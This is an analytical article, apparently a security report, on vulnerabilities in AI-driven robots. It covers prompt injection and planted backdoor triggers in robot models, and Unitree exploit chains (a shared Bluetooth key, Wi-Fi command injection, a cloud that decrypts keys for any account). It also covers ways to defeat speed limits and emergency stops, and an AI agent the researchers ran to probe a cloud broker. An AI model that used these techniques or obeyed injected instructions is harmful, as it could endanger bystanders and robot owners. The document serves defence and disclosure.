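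Bao and colleagues admit they can't estimate how common the problem is and that many scenes allow no successful attack. This contradicts their claim that an attacker can "always" steer a robot into such a failure. Their most practical remedy is to stop users from inserting new tasks ahead of scheduled ones. A full fix would need a filter that looks further ahead and guarantees that the robot will still have a safe movement available. Building such a filter remains an open research problem.

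### Are these vulnerabilities?

The command-injection flaw in Universal Robots' PolyScope software is a useful comparison because it gets a clear yes to all four questions.

| Flaw | Located? | Reproduced? | Patched? | Numbered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyScope command injection | Yes, in the code that handles the input | Yes | Yes, in a new version | Yes |
| Manipulated instructions | Seldom to one place in the model | Often, but not always with the same wording | Partly | Usually as a flaw in the application |
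| Misleading images | Seldom to one place in the model | Depends on what the camera sees | Partly | Usually as a flaw in the application |
| Planted trigger | To a set of model files at best | Almost always, once the trigger is known | Yes, if a clean copy exists | Unsettled |
| Safety-filter flaw | Yes, in the rule and its settings | Yes, in the same scene | For some scenes | Possible, as a flaw in a product |

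A planted trigger is hard to find because inspecting the numbers in a model doesn't show what they do. In the Binghamton study, the trigger must be in the soft prompt because nothing else changed, but an owner who knows this still doesn't know what the trigger is. Ordinary testing may not help either. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the robot's own past actions. It worked in nearly every trial and didn't affect the robot's normal tasks. In the only failed trial, the robot started near a door and left the room before the attack could begin.

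These weaknesses differ from software flaws most in how they can be patched. A developer can train a model to refuse one manipulated request, but an attacker can rephrase it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* predicts that the problem will never be fully solved. Defences against planted triggers also have gaps. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) presents a filter that hides the background of the camera image, but an attacker could get around it by putting the trigger on the object the robot is handling, and it doesn't cover triggers made of words. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) uses physical robots, including two humanoids, to test a method of erasing visual triggers, but many of the defences listed in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) have been tested only in simulation.

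The public numbering systems already cover part of this problem. CWE-1427 describes unsafe handling of prompts, and CIRCL's *CWE 1427* lists it as a subtype of command injection. The classification fits because the model, like PolyScope, treats outside text as an instruction. But while a program can guard against command injection by neutralising a known list of special characters, a model often cannot tell a malicious sentence from a legitimate one.

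CVE numbers are for flaws in products. NVIDIA argues that a model on its own usually shouldn't get one, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it, as with the LeRobot flaw. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it publishes models itself, but a working group advising the CVE Board also found that most issues arise in applications.

A robot that attacks a hand when it hears a secret word clearly has a vulnerability, because an attacker can use the weakness, however hard it is to find or repair. But NVIDIA is right that the product matters. The same planted trigger would produce a disturbing recipe in a recipe app, but it produces a movement in the robot, because the robot carries out the plan without an effective check. So the vulnerability belongs to the robot as a whole, even if its cause is in the model.

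### Is the model or the surrounding system the bigger risk?

From their audit of the Go2, Huang and colleagues concluded that the dominant risks come from the system around the model. Their argument has four premises:

1. A robot depends on many parts besides its AI model, such as its Bluetooth set-up, phone app, cloud service and USB port.
2. Nine of the ten flaws in the Go2 were in those parts.
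3. An attacker who uses such a flaw can bypass the model, so even a perfectly aligned model would not protect the robot.
4. The Go2 is representative of other legged and humanoid robots.

The third premise is the strongest. Someone who can log in to the robot's computer can change the programs that control the motors, regardless of what the model would refuse to do. Together with the first premise, this shows that a safe model isn't enough to make a robot safe.

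The second premise is accurate, but a count of flaws doesn't measure how much harm they could cause, and it depends on where the testers looked. Huang and colleagues tested the model with far fewer methods than they used on the rest of the robot. A team that specialised in manipulated instructions might have found most of its flaws in the model.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from one robot. Many other robots have had similar system flaws, but most of the researchers who found them, like the auditors, didn't test an AI model, and some of those robots barely had one. Their findings therefore can't show that model flaws are less important than system flaws.

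A more serious objection is that the balance of risk shifts from the rest of the system to the model as models get more control. The Go2's model flaw produced insults and role-play, and the audit didn't demonstrate a dangerous movement. In *TrapVLA* (2026), by contrast, the model used camera images and instructions to control a physical arm, and planted triggers made the arm fail in ways the attacker had chosen. The auditors could reply that a more capable model also makes a hijacked robot more dangerous. That is a good reason to keep securing the system, but it doesn't show that the system is still the larger risk. Manufacturers also know how to fix shared keys and missing logins, and if they do, model flaws will make up a larger share of the remaining vulnerabilities.

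A secure connection also does not prevent a bad plan from reaching the robot. In the Binghamton study, the server and the robot's software could both be genuine, and in the safety-filter study every request was authorised. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an instruction with no harmful words can still cause a hazardous movement, which a check on the text alone may miss.

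Huang and colleagues partly answer this by also recommending that conversation be kept separate from motor control. An independent check could then stop a bad plan before it reached the motors. Digital signatures would also show whether anyone had altered a soft prompt after the manufacturer approved it, but not whether the supplier had planted a trigger beforehand. But if every check outside the model counts as part of "the system", the auditors' thesis becomes almost impossible to disprove.

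Their narrower claim, that securing a robot takes more than aligning its model, is well supported. Their claim about dominant risks was reasonable for the Go2 they tested but is unproven for robots in general. Feng and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with the audit, are more cautious and say that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began.

### How one layer can compromise another

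An attacker with root access can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or switch off the safety filter. If the robot stores a soft prompt, replacing that one small file could be enough to plant a trigger. Even if the manufacturer later fixed the flaw that let the attacker in, the trigger would remain unless the update also replaced the model's files. An owner who tried a few ordinary requests would probably not notice the change.

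A manipulated model can also give an attacker access to the rest of the robot. heise online's *39C3* reports that researchers used manipulated instructions to make the G1's voice agent run operating system commands. A login wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was a legitimate part of the robot and used access it already had.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority but an outsider decides how it uses that authority. The best protection is to give the program less authority. For example, a voice agent could choose only from a short list of movements, while a separate program enforces limits on speed and force. The agent might still choose the wrong movement, but it couldn't open a command line.

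## From a software flaw to physical harm

A single flaw rarely lets an attacker go from sending a radio signal to moving a robot's limbs. The best-documented attacks on robots chain flaws together, with each one giving the attacker what the next requires. Researchers published two such chains, UniPwn and UniBLEed, against Unitree's robots eleven months apart. Both give the attacker root access to the robot's computer. Whether that leads to an injury depends on the hardware and software between the computer and the motors.

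### UniPwn: a shared key and a hidden command

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn on 20 September 2025. As far as IEEE Spectrum knew, it was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. It also worked on four-legged models because the affected robots share firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

The attacker starts with the Bluetooth key, which Unitree had built into all of these robots and Makris had already posted on X in July. To pass the robot's check on who is connecting, the attacker only has to encrypt one fixed word with that key. The attacker then sends Wi-Fi details with a command hidden in the network name or password. When the robot tries to join the network, it runs the command with root access.

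| Step | Vulnerability class | Would fixing only this step break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt messages with the shared key | Weak cryptography (hard-coded key) | Yes, for strangers, if each robot had its own secret key |
| Pass the identity check | Authentication that an attacker can bypass | No, if the new check relied on the same key |
| Hide a command in the Wi-Fi details | Unsafe input handling (command injection) | Yes, but a stranger could still change the robot's Wi-Fi settings |

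For the second row, a better identity check would not keep out an attacker who has the shared key. Even if the robot sent each phone a new random number to encrypt, the attacker could encrypt it as easily as the owner's phone could. Requiring a button press on the robot would work better, because the key does not help an attacker press the button.

Unitree promised updates within days of the disclosure. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covered a video in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password. A robot without the update would still allow this, so the video doesn't show that the fix failed.

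### UniBLEed: a better key and a careless cloud

The G1 EDU that Olivier Laflamme attacked in 2026 seems to have had its own key, which would have stopped UniPwn's first step. UniBLEed, which he published on 27 August, got around this by requesting the key from Unitree.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes an attack on a Unitree robot that began over Bluetooth. The robot gave any nearby Bluetooth device an encrypted package containing the robot's key. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the package, but it did so for any logged-in account. With the key, the attacker could open the robot's Wi-Fi settings and connect it to a hotspot the attacker controlled. Two software errors then gave the attacker root access.

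| Step | Vulnerability class | Would fixing only this step break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the encrypted key without pairing | Missing authentication | Yes, if pairing required a button press on the robot |
| Have the cloud decrypt it | Missing authorisation (no ownership check) | Yes, for strangers who don't already have the key |
| Insert text into the Wi-Fi configuration | Unsafe input handling | Unclear, because the owner's phone can normally choose the network anyway |
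| Find out where a program sits in memory | Unsafe input handling (path traversal) | Probably, because the next step is unreliable without this information |
| Overflow that program's memory | Unsafe input handling (buffer overflow) | Probably not |

Repairing only the buffer overflow (CVE-2026-76640) would probably leave an attacker another way in. The path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-76639, can by itself give root access to an attacker on the robot's network, and by that stage of UniBLEed the robot is already on the attacker's hotspot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes the flaw as a short chain that combines a connection to the robot's middleware that requires no login, a key file that every user of the computer can read, and the path traversal.

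The missing ownership check was the best place to break the attack chain quickly, because Unitree could fix it on its own servers, and did so in July 2026, without owners having to install anything. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker now needs either an account bound to the target robot or a previously obtained key for it. Someone who collected keys before the fix might still get in, unless Unitree has replaced those keys.

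VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* classifies CVE-2026-76640 as missing authentication and a memory error. Neither label covers the flaw that Unitree fixed first.

The robot's own software took longer to patch. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The update reportedly blocks the attack chain, but Laflamme had not checked it. He had found the flaws in versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on one hardware revision of the EDU edition, according to Хакер, so Paganini's statement that the attack worked on "any G1" in Bluetooth range is too broad.

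### Can a hacked robot infect the next one?

A robot hacked over Bluetooth can use its own Bluetooth radio to attack nearby robots. Makris and Finisterre said that UniPwn could spread this way without human help, but IEEE Spectrum's account of their work describes no test of it. Laflamme tested the idea with two G1s in one room, though Unitree's cloud fix has since stopped the exact method he used from working.

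Hackers gave a similar demonstration in 2025 at GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that they took over one robot by talking to its AI agent, then used it to compromise a second robot that was offline. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) says the second takeover needed less than three minutes and that the robots communicated by NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards. NFC normally works over only a few centimetres, so Bluetooth seems more likely.

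These tests prove that an attack can spread from one robot to a second, but an outbreak requires each hacked robot to infect more than one other on average. Suppose each comes within range of five others and succeeds against 80% of those that are vulnerable. If all five are vulnerable, it infects an average of four, and the number of hacked robots grows quickly. If four of the five have the update, it infects an average of 0.8, and the outbreak dies away. A worm would spread much more easily in a warehouse full of identical humanoids than in a city with a few dozen scattered among its laboratories.

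UniPwn was also better suited to spreading than UniBLEed because it needed only the shared key, which an infected robot could carry. An attacker using UniBLEed had to request each new robot's key from Unitree's cloud, so Unitree could have noticed a burst of requests and blocked the account.

### What researchers did to a factory arm

The closest study of what an attacker can do after taking over a robot's controller dates from 2017. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, attacked an ABB IRB140, a six-axis arm that works inside a cage. They set out three requirements that an industrial robot should meet:

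- **Accuracy:** it reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable margin of error.
- **Integrity:** it executes its control logic correctly, so that bad instructions can't damage its own parts.
- **Safety:** it gives operators correct information and lets them stop it quickly and safely.

The researchers got in through several familiar classes of vulnerability. A hard-coded login gave them access to a command-injection flaw, which let them switch off the controller's user accounts. The controller encrypted its important settings, but anyone who had its firmware could work out the keys. The teach pendant, the handheld screen from which an operator programs and steers the arm, accepted unsigned firmware. ABB later patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities.

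To violate accuracy, Quarta and colleagues changed one number. The controller constantly compares each joint's actual angle with the intended one and corrects the difference. Part of this correction is:

correction = *K* × error

They halved *K* for the first joint, so this part of the formula produced half as much correction for the same error. When commanded to move in a straight line, the arm strayed from its normal path by up to nearly 2 mm. That could ruin a precisely machined part. An error like this in a car-body weld could also weaken the car, and a driver who has never been near the robot might get hurt.

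For the safety test, they altered the pendant's display to show that the motors were off and the arm was in manual mode, when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. An operator who believed the display might have entered the cage, though nobody did in the test.

The researchers stopped the integrity test before anything moved, because the installation had cost about $75,000 and they had no permission to risk breaking it. They loaded false calibration data that should have driven the joints past their physical limits, then showed the files to a technician, who confirmed that they would wreck the arm.

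The researchers therefore measured the effect on accuracy, but the destruction of the arm is an expert's prediction. The safety result is only partly demonstrated. The display was misleading, which violates the requirement as the researchers defined it, but how an operator would have reacted is a guess.

### What can still stop the robot

Some robots work without a cage, so people rely on limits to how hard the robot can hit or squeeze them. Quarta and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that sets maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body when people work with these collaborative robots.

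Speed matters a great deal here. If the part of the body that gets hit behaves roughly like a spring, the highest force in a collision is:

*F* = *v* · √(*m* · *s*)

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *m* is the effective mass of the moving part and *s* is the stiffness of the body part. With a mass of 5 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a collision produces about 150 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and about 920 newtons at 1.5 metres per second. An attacker who can raise the speed limit sixfold can therefore raise the force of a collision sixfold without changing the force setting.

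The controller also has to estimate forces from data about the arm and its load. Quarta and colleagues warn that false values for the load's weight or shape could make the robot apply more force than the safety limit allows.

An emergency stop can work in two ways. In the safer design, the button opens an electrical circuit and relays cut power to the motors. A hacked computer can't close that circuit again. In the other design, the button sends a program a message to stop the robot, and an attacker may be able to block the message. Wireless pendants have the same problem.

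Many robots also have a separate safety controller, which detects dangerous conditions and can stop the motors independently of the main computer. On the ABB arm, this was a board that users couldn't reprogram, built mainly from simple circuits and relays. It was wired to the emergency stop and to the dead-man switch, which an operator must keep pressed while steering the arm by hand.

| Protection | Can an attacker who controls the main computer defeat it? |
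|---|---|
| Speed and force limits in the main computer | Yes, by changing the settings or the program |
| Emergency stop that sends a message | Often, by blocking or ignoring the message |
| Emergency stop wired to relays | Not directly, but a false display can persuade people that they don't need it |
| Separate safety controller | Only by changing its settings or firmware, or by feeding it false readings that it has no other way to check |
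| Cage whose gate is wired to cut the power | Not through software |

Keeping safety functions separate from a robot's main control system helps only if an attacker can't tamper with them. MiR's safety controllers were separate devices, but an attacker could use the default password on older ones to disable the emergency stop. On ABB's YuMi, a collaborative robot, the operator switches between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen instead of with a physical key. Quarta and colleagues concluded from its code that an attacker could change the mode unnoticed, but they didn't have a YuMi to test.

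Even a wired stop works only if someone presses it in time. An arm moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre in half a second, about the time a surprised person takes to react. Factories also sometimes change the standard protections. In a survey for the 2017 study, 60% of respondents had customised their robots' safety measures, though only 20 people answered.

Humanoids have fewer of these barriers. They walk among people, so a cage would defeat their purpose, and cutting the power makes them fall over. On the G1, the computer that UniBLEed takes over also controls the motors. Laflamme says an attacker could turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). He does not claim to have done this, but the inference is reasonable for any safety check that runs on that computer, including software filters like those Bao and colleagues tested. A limit that the motor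 controllers enforce themselves would be harder to remove, provided the controllers accept only signed firmware.

### From staged punches to real intrusions

Researchers have made a hijacked humanoid robot behave aggressively. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration by Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy. About a minute after Qu began, a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at a Yicai reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan explained that the attacker first takes over the robot remotely, then bypasses the official controller and commands the motors directly. At GEEKCon, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and knocked it to the ground.

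These were staged events, and neither report gives the force with which the robot could hit. They still show that an attacker who controls the computer can, in practice, move the body of at least some humanoids. The attack DeGeurin reported, with a plastic knife and a plastic hand, shows something similar for a compromised AI model.

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, judged that 81 of 255 robot vulnerabilities in its database could seriously affect physical safety. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that this figure is the group's own analysis, not a count of actual attacks.

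Malicious attacks on robots in use are much rarer in the public record. The clearest case is from May 2024, when someone took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several US cities. Australia's ABC News reported that the intruder shouted racist abuse through the speakers and, in Los Angeles, chased a family's dog with the vacuum. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. But the camera and remote control also required a PIN. Researchers had already shown that only the phone app checked this PIN, so an attacker could bypass it. An intruder who combined this flaw with reused passwords would not have needed root access.

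The Ecovacs intrusions frightened people, but ABC News reported no injuries. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a malicious attack on a robot hurting anyone. Robots do hurt people in other ways. Xu Zikai, a researcher whom Qiao quotes, said that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. He did not attribute either incident to an attack.

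This record is only partly reassuring, because a hacked robot and a faulty one can look the same to a bystander, and an owner without good logs may never find out which it was. But an attack that seriously injured someone would probably lead to an investigation, so a large number of hidden cases seems unlikely.

Criminals may also gain more from using a hacked robot for extortion than from hurting people with it. Quarta and colleagues quote a vice-president of the robot maker FANUC as saying that unplanned downtime can cost a factory $20,000 in potential profit per minute. An attacker who can stop the production line could therefore demand a ransom.

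### Spying and reaching other networks

An attacker can use a robot for surveillance without the last steps needed to injure someone. With root access, the attacker can usually use the robot's camera and microphones, regardless of its emergency stop, and can also walk the robot to a better viewpoint. Makris was particularly worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 that was vulnerable to UniPwn. He told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had tried to warn the police and got no answer.

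A robot can also raise security concerns without an attacker, through the data it sends to its manufacturer. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of the data a G1 sent to outside servers. It included battery readings, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of every joint, and a list of running services. They also found audio, video and 3D mapping data on the robot's internal network, but acknowledge they could not confirm that any of it left the robot. This weakens Mayoral-Vilches's claim that the G1 sent such data to outside servers.

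Their data figures are also puzzling. A report of about 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages roughly 0.0001 megabits per second, yet they give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. A longer recording would show whether the robot was sending a great deal besides these reports or the higher figure describes a short burst.

A hacked robot can also be used to attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed their AI agent, CAI, on the G1 and told it to look for ways into Unitree's cloud. The agent mapped the robot's connections and tried to log in to the message broker anonymously, but the login was rejected. It then prepared to log in with the robot's own certificate, but the researchers stopped it for ethical reasons. The test shows that a G1 can run such an agent, but not whether the attack would have worked.

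The paper also says that a humanoid could help attackers move through "air-gapped facilities", whose computers have no connection to outside networks. The researchers didn't test this. It is plausible where a robot carries a radio into a building that strangers can't enter, and the GEEKCon demonstration showed that a hacked robot can compromise an offline one nearby. But the computers there would also need a wireless vulnerability, and a hacked phone in an employee's pocket could do much the same.

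Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to put Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Isolating the network limits what a hacked robot can reach, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting in over Bluetooth and moving the robot to another network. Turning off Bluetooth would stop both Unitree attack chains, but owners may have no ordinary setting for it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners need to hack the robot themselves to really secure it.

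## How flaws are reported, numbered and scored

Most owners can't repair a robot's software, so they depend on the manufacturer, which often learns of a flaw only from an outside researcher. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the manufacturer first and publishes the flaw once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. Other organisations may then give the flaw a CVE number and a severity score, which help owners decide how urgently to act.

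Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find a flaw in the middleware's common packages to keep it private until a fix is out or 90 days have passed, which is a common deadline. Open Robotics normally replies within two business days and may bring in a neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC, if a flaw is widespread. It also promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Testing a working robot without its owner's consent breaks the policy, because someone could get hurt.

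Without a deadline, a manufacturer could put off a repair indefinitely. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* argues that deadlines lead to faster fixes and so leave attackers less time to use each flaw. But a robot update may need weeks of testing, since a mistake could make the machine fall over. Publishing an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers as well as owners. It seems better to let the researcher extend the deadline when the manufacturer is making visible progress.

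### The Go2 report

Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng took roughly this approach with two flaws in the Unitree Go2. Both let an attacker run code on the robot, one through its open DDS messaging and the other through the phone app. The dates below come mainly from Laflamme's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | The researchers find the first flaw, two days after receiving the robot |
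| 29 October | They ask Unitree how to report it |
| 30 October | Unitree replies and asks them to try newer firmware, on which they find the second flaw |
| 6 November | Their confidential report leaks onto X |
| 10 and 18 November | Unitree reproduces the first flaw, then the second |
| 19 November | Unitree opens an official reporting programme |
| 30 December | The researchers send a 60-day disclosure notice |
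| 5 January 2026 | They try to reserve a CVE number |
| 20 February | They approach VulnCheck, which reserves two numbers within hours |
| 24 February | Unitree releases firmware 1.1.13 |
| 26 February | The researchers publish, and the CVE record for the first flaw appears ten minutes later |

The flaws were published 120 days after first contact, 30 days later than a strict 90-day deadline would have allowed. Unitree took 11 days from receiving the details to reproduce the first flaw, and 15 days to reproduce the second. Once a manufacturer has reproduced a flaw, the researcher no longer has to argue that it is real.

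The leak shows a risk of reporting early. The researchers had put their report at an unlisted web address they gave only to Unitree, but a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted it on X. Laflamme believes this was an honest mistake, and the researcher removed the post when asked. Still, someone had passed the report on without permission, months before a fix was ready. Some organisations ask for reports by encrypted email, but encryption can't stop the recipient from sharing them.

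It is unclear when Unitree fixed the second flaw. The company said in December that it had already released a fix, which the researchers didn't test, but firmware 1.1.13 addressed the same flaw in February. Owners had only two days to install that update before the details became public.

Laflamme nevertheless describes Unitree's security team as prompt and respectful, but understaffed. His later report on the G1 humanoid earned $6,700 in bounties, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. By contrast, one unnamed robot manufacturer said in 2018 that it didn't need bounties because it had no flaws, according to *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*.

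### When a manufacturer refuses reports

Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". A researcher in this position must either stay silent, which leaves customers unaware of the danger, or publish, which tells attackers about flaws that nobody is repairing. The researchers published and said they were withholding exploit details until patches were available, though their paper is quite specific about several flaws.

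A neutral coordinator can sometimes help. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported the PolyScope flaw in Universal Robots' arms through CISA and a CERT/CC platform, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, and the manufacturer released a patch. A coordinator can't force an unwilling company to write a patch, but it can try other contacts and make the report harder to dismiss as a stranger's complaint.

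Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say Hypershell's refusal fits a pattern among East Asian manufacturers, but a handful of cases can't establish a regional pattern in either direction. Unitree had just handled reports from two of the paper's eight authors, Laflamme and Peng, fairly well. The American company SharkNinja took 131 days to fix its vacuum cleaners' cloud permissions, slightly longer than Unitree took to release firmware 1.1.13.

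### Who assigns CVE numbers

Researchers can't number their own discoveries unless they belong to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation permitted to assign numbers within a defined area. Some authorities are government bodies, such as CISA, which numbered a certificate-checking flaw in the Ecovacs app (GCVE, 2025). Others are security companies, such as Alias Robotics, which is an authority under Spain's INCIBE. It numbered flaws in MiR's robots, but GCVE (2020) shows no recent numbers from it.

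The security company VicOne covers robots specifically. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, VicOne reproduces a reported flaw, reserves a number for it, works with the manufacturer on a fix and then publishes the flaw. It doesn't accept flaws in products that have reached the end of their supported life. This leaves a gap, because a robot can keep working for years after its manufacturer stops updating it.

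The CVE record for the first Go2 flaw, as shown by GCVE (2026), lists the affected firmware, two severity scores and the CWE type, which is missing authentication. That type is correct but incomplete, because the robot also ran whatever code it received, and ran it with root access. A count of flaws by CWE type would include only the missing authentication.

CISA added that a demonstration exploit existed, that attackers couldn't easily automate the attack, and that a successful one would give them total control. The record also includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 1 October 2026 the estimate was 0.44%. The model is trained on recorded attacks, and few organisations monitor their robots for attacks, so the low estimate probably shouldn't reassure a Go2 owner much.

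### The US database narrows its analysis

New CVE records also go into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST. NIST staff "enrich" the records by adding details such as standard product identifiers, which software can match against an organisation's equipment list.

In the Go2 record, VulnCheck's data fields list firmware 1.1.11 as affected, but only the description mentions that this applies to the EDU edition. A program that read just the fields would raise a false alarm about an ordinary Go2. The NVD entry avoids this mistake because it has a separate identifier for the EDU firmware.

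On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. The number of submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST had enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still couldn't keep up. According to The Hacker News (2026), it now gives priority to three groups:

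- flaws that CISA lists as known to have been exploited
- flaws in software that the US government uses
- flaws in "critical software", which includes programs with special privileges and those that control access to data or industrial equipment

Some factory robots may qualify under the last category, but a flaw in a vacuum cleaner or a hobbyist's robot dog probably won't unless someone exploits it. NIST still lists such flaws, and anyone can email it to request that one be enriched. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

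NIST has also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the numbering authority has provided one. This avoids duplicate work but removes an independent check. The authority may be the manufacturer, which has a reason to score a flaw low, or a security company, which may benefit from a high score.

The number of reported flaws is likely to keep growing as AI finds more of them. By November 2026 the rate of new CVEs had risen by more than 130% since 2025, according to a security firm's analysis reported in ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*. The US government has set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the programme's promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

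### Is a CVE number still worth having?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for their 38 findings. Their argument is roughly this:

1. AI agents find flaws faster than public databases can process them.
2. Those databases were already failing. In 2024, 93.4% of newly submitted CVEs went unanalysed for months.
3. A robot's flaws can involve its radio, app, cloud service and firmware, and the CVE system was never designed to coordinate so many repairs.
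4. Some manufacturers refuse to repair flaws even when they know about them.
5. A CVE number therefore does little to improve security and mainly gives researchers a credential.

The first two premises look sound, and NIST's cutback a month later supports them. The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because CVE numbers are meant to let databases and security tools be linked and compared, not to make manufacturers repair anything. That purpose comes from the CVE programme's own definition, quoted in a ROS forum thread also called *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*.

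Staff at a hospital with 40 delivery robots are unlikely to read every new security paper, but they can use software that compares the hospital's equipment with published vulnerability records. The software will miss any flaw that has no record, so the hospital might buy an unsafe model or leave one on an open network.

NIST's cutback makes this less reliable, but the numbers are still useful because any data provider needs a common way to identify each flaw. In THREATCON1's *2026 Agenda*, VulnCheck advertises a session on replacing the NVD with another provider's data, which it says existing tools can already read. VulnCheck sells such data, so it has an interest in promoting the switch.

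The reply is weaker for home robots, since hardly anyone scans them for vulnerabilities. Hookii's customers couldn't have used a record to fix the company's cloud, but a retailer or an insurer could have used it as a warning.

The authors' own experience also weakens their argument. Laflamme and Peng had obtained two numbers for the Go2 flaws only weeks earlier. Their first attempt apparently failed, but VulnCheck then issued the numbers within hours. Alias Robotics is itself a numbering authority and could probably have issued many of the 38 numbers.

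### Two databases of robot flaws

Alias Robotics had tried to improve on the CVE system years earlier. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) reports that a search of the CVE list for "robot" found only 43 entries. Many robot entries also lacked details needed to reproduce the flaw, such as which system the finder had tested.

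RVD is a public list on GitHub. Anyone with an account can submit a flaw, which the maintainers review. Entries use CWE types and existing CVE numbers. The designers wanted each entry to include a ready-made software environment for reproducing the flaw. Manufacturers normally get 90 days before a flaw is published.

According to Alias Robotics, the list had more than 280 flaws at launch, but most of these were apparently the 236 weaknesses it recorded in ROS 2, many of which an attacker may never have been able to use. The 2019 paper's counts by manufacturer aren't a reliable measure of security either, because a company's count is higher if researchers study it closely or if it publishes its own flaws. ABB had 61 of the 102 vulnerabilities, ten times as many as its competitor Fanuc.

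RVD seems to have become less active. In May 2024, the newest entries on Alias Robotics' *Issues* page were from February 2023, although this doesn't prove that the project has ended.

The Robotic Hacking Community launched a newer database on 2 December 2026. It covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these figures, based on data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
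|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 (all products) | 79.1% |
| An attacker can exploit it over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 (robots) | 65.5% |
| Evidence confirms a fix | 127 of 255 (robots) | 49.8% |
| The group thinks it could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 (robots) | 31.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of the 1,134 records behind the first figure are specific to robots, so the second figure is better evidence that robots can usually be attacked remotely.

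Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. Physical access still matters, because a remote attack like the one on Shark vacuum cleaners can begin with opening a single unit. The count may also be too low if researchers are less inclined to report flaws that require physical access, or manufacturers less inclined to number them.

In AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix, a much higher share than in robots. Some of this gap is probably real, since robots are harder to update than programs. But much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a fix in the code, whereas a robot maker may fix its cloud service without announcing it. A flaw with no confirmed fix may therefore already have been fixed.

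Like any count of published flaws, these figures also depend on which robots researchers choose to test. One team with a fast AI agent can add dozens of entries in a day. Readers can use the database to look up flaws in a particular product, but not to judge which brand is safest.

VicOne, which sells robot security, helped build the database and calls the community "vendor-neutral" on its website. But according to the community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the community's events. The figures may still be right, but someone independent should check them, especially the safety judgements.

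### Calculating a CVSS score

The base score in CVSS 3.1 combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the attack could do. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) works through the formula for version 3.0, which differs only in a rounding detail.

The first part is:

exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × interaction

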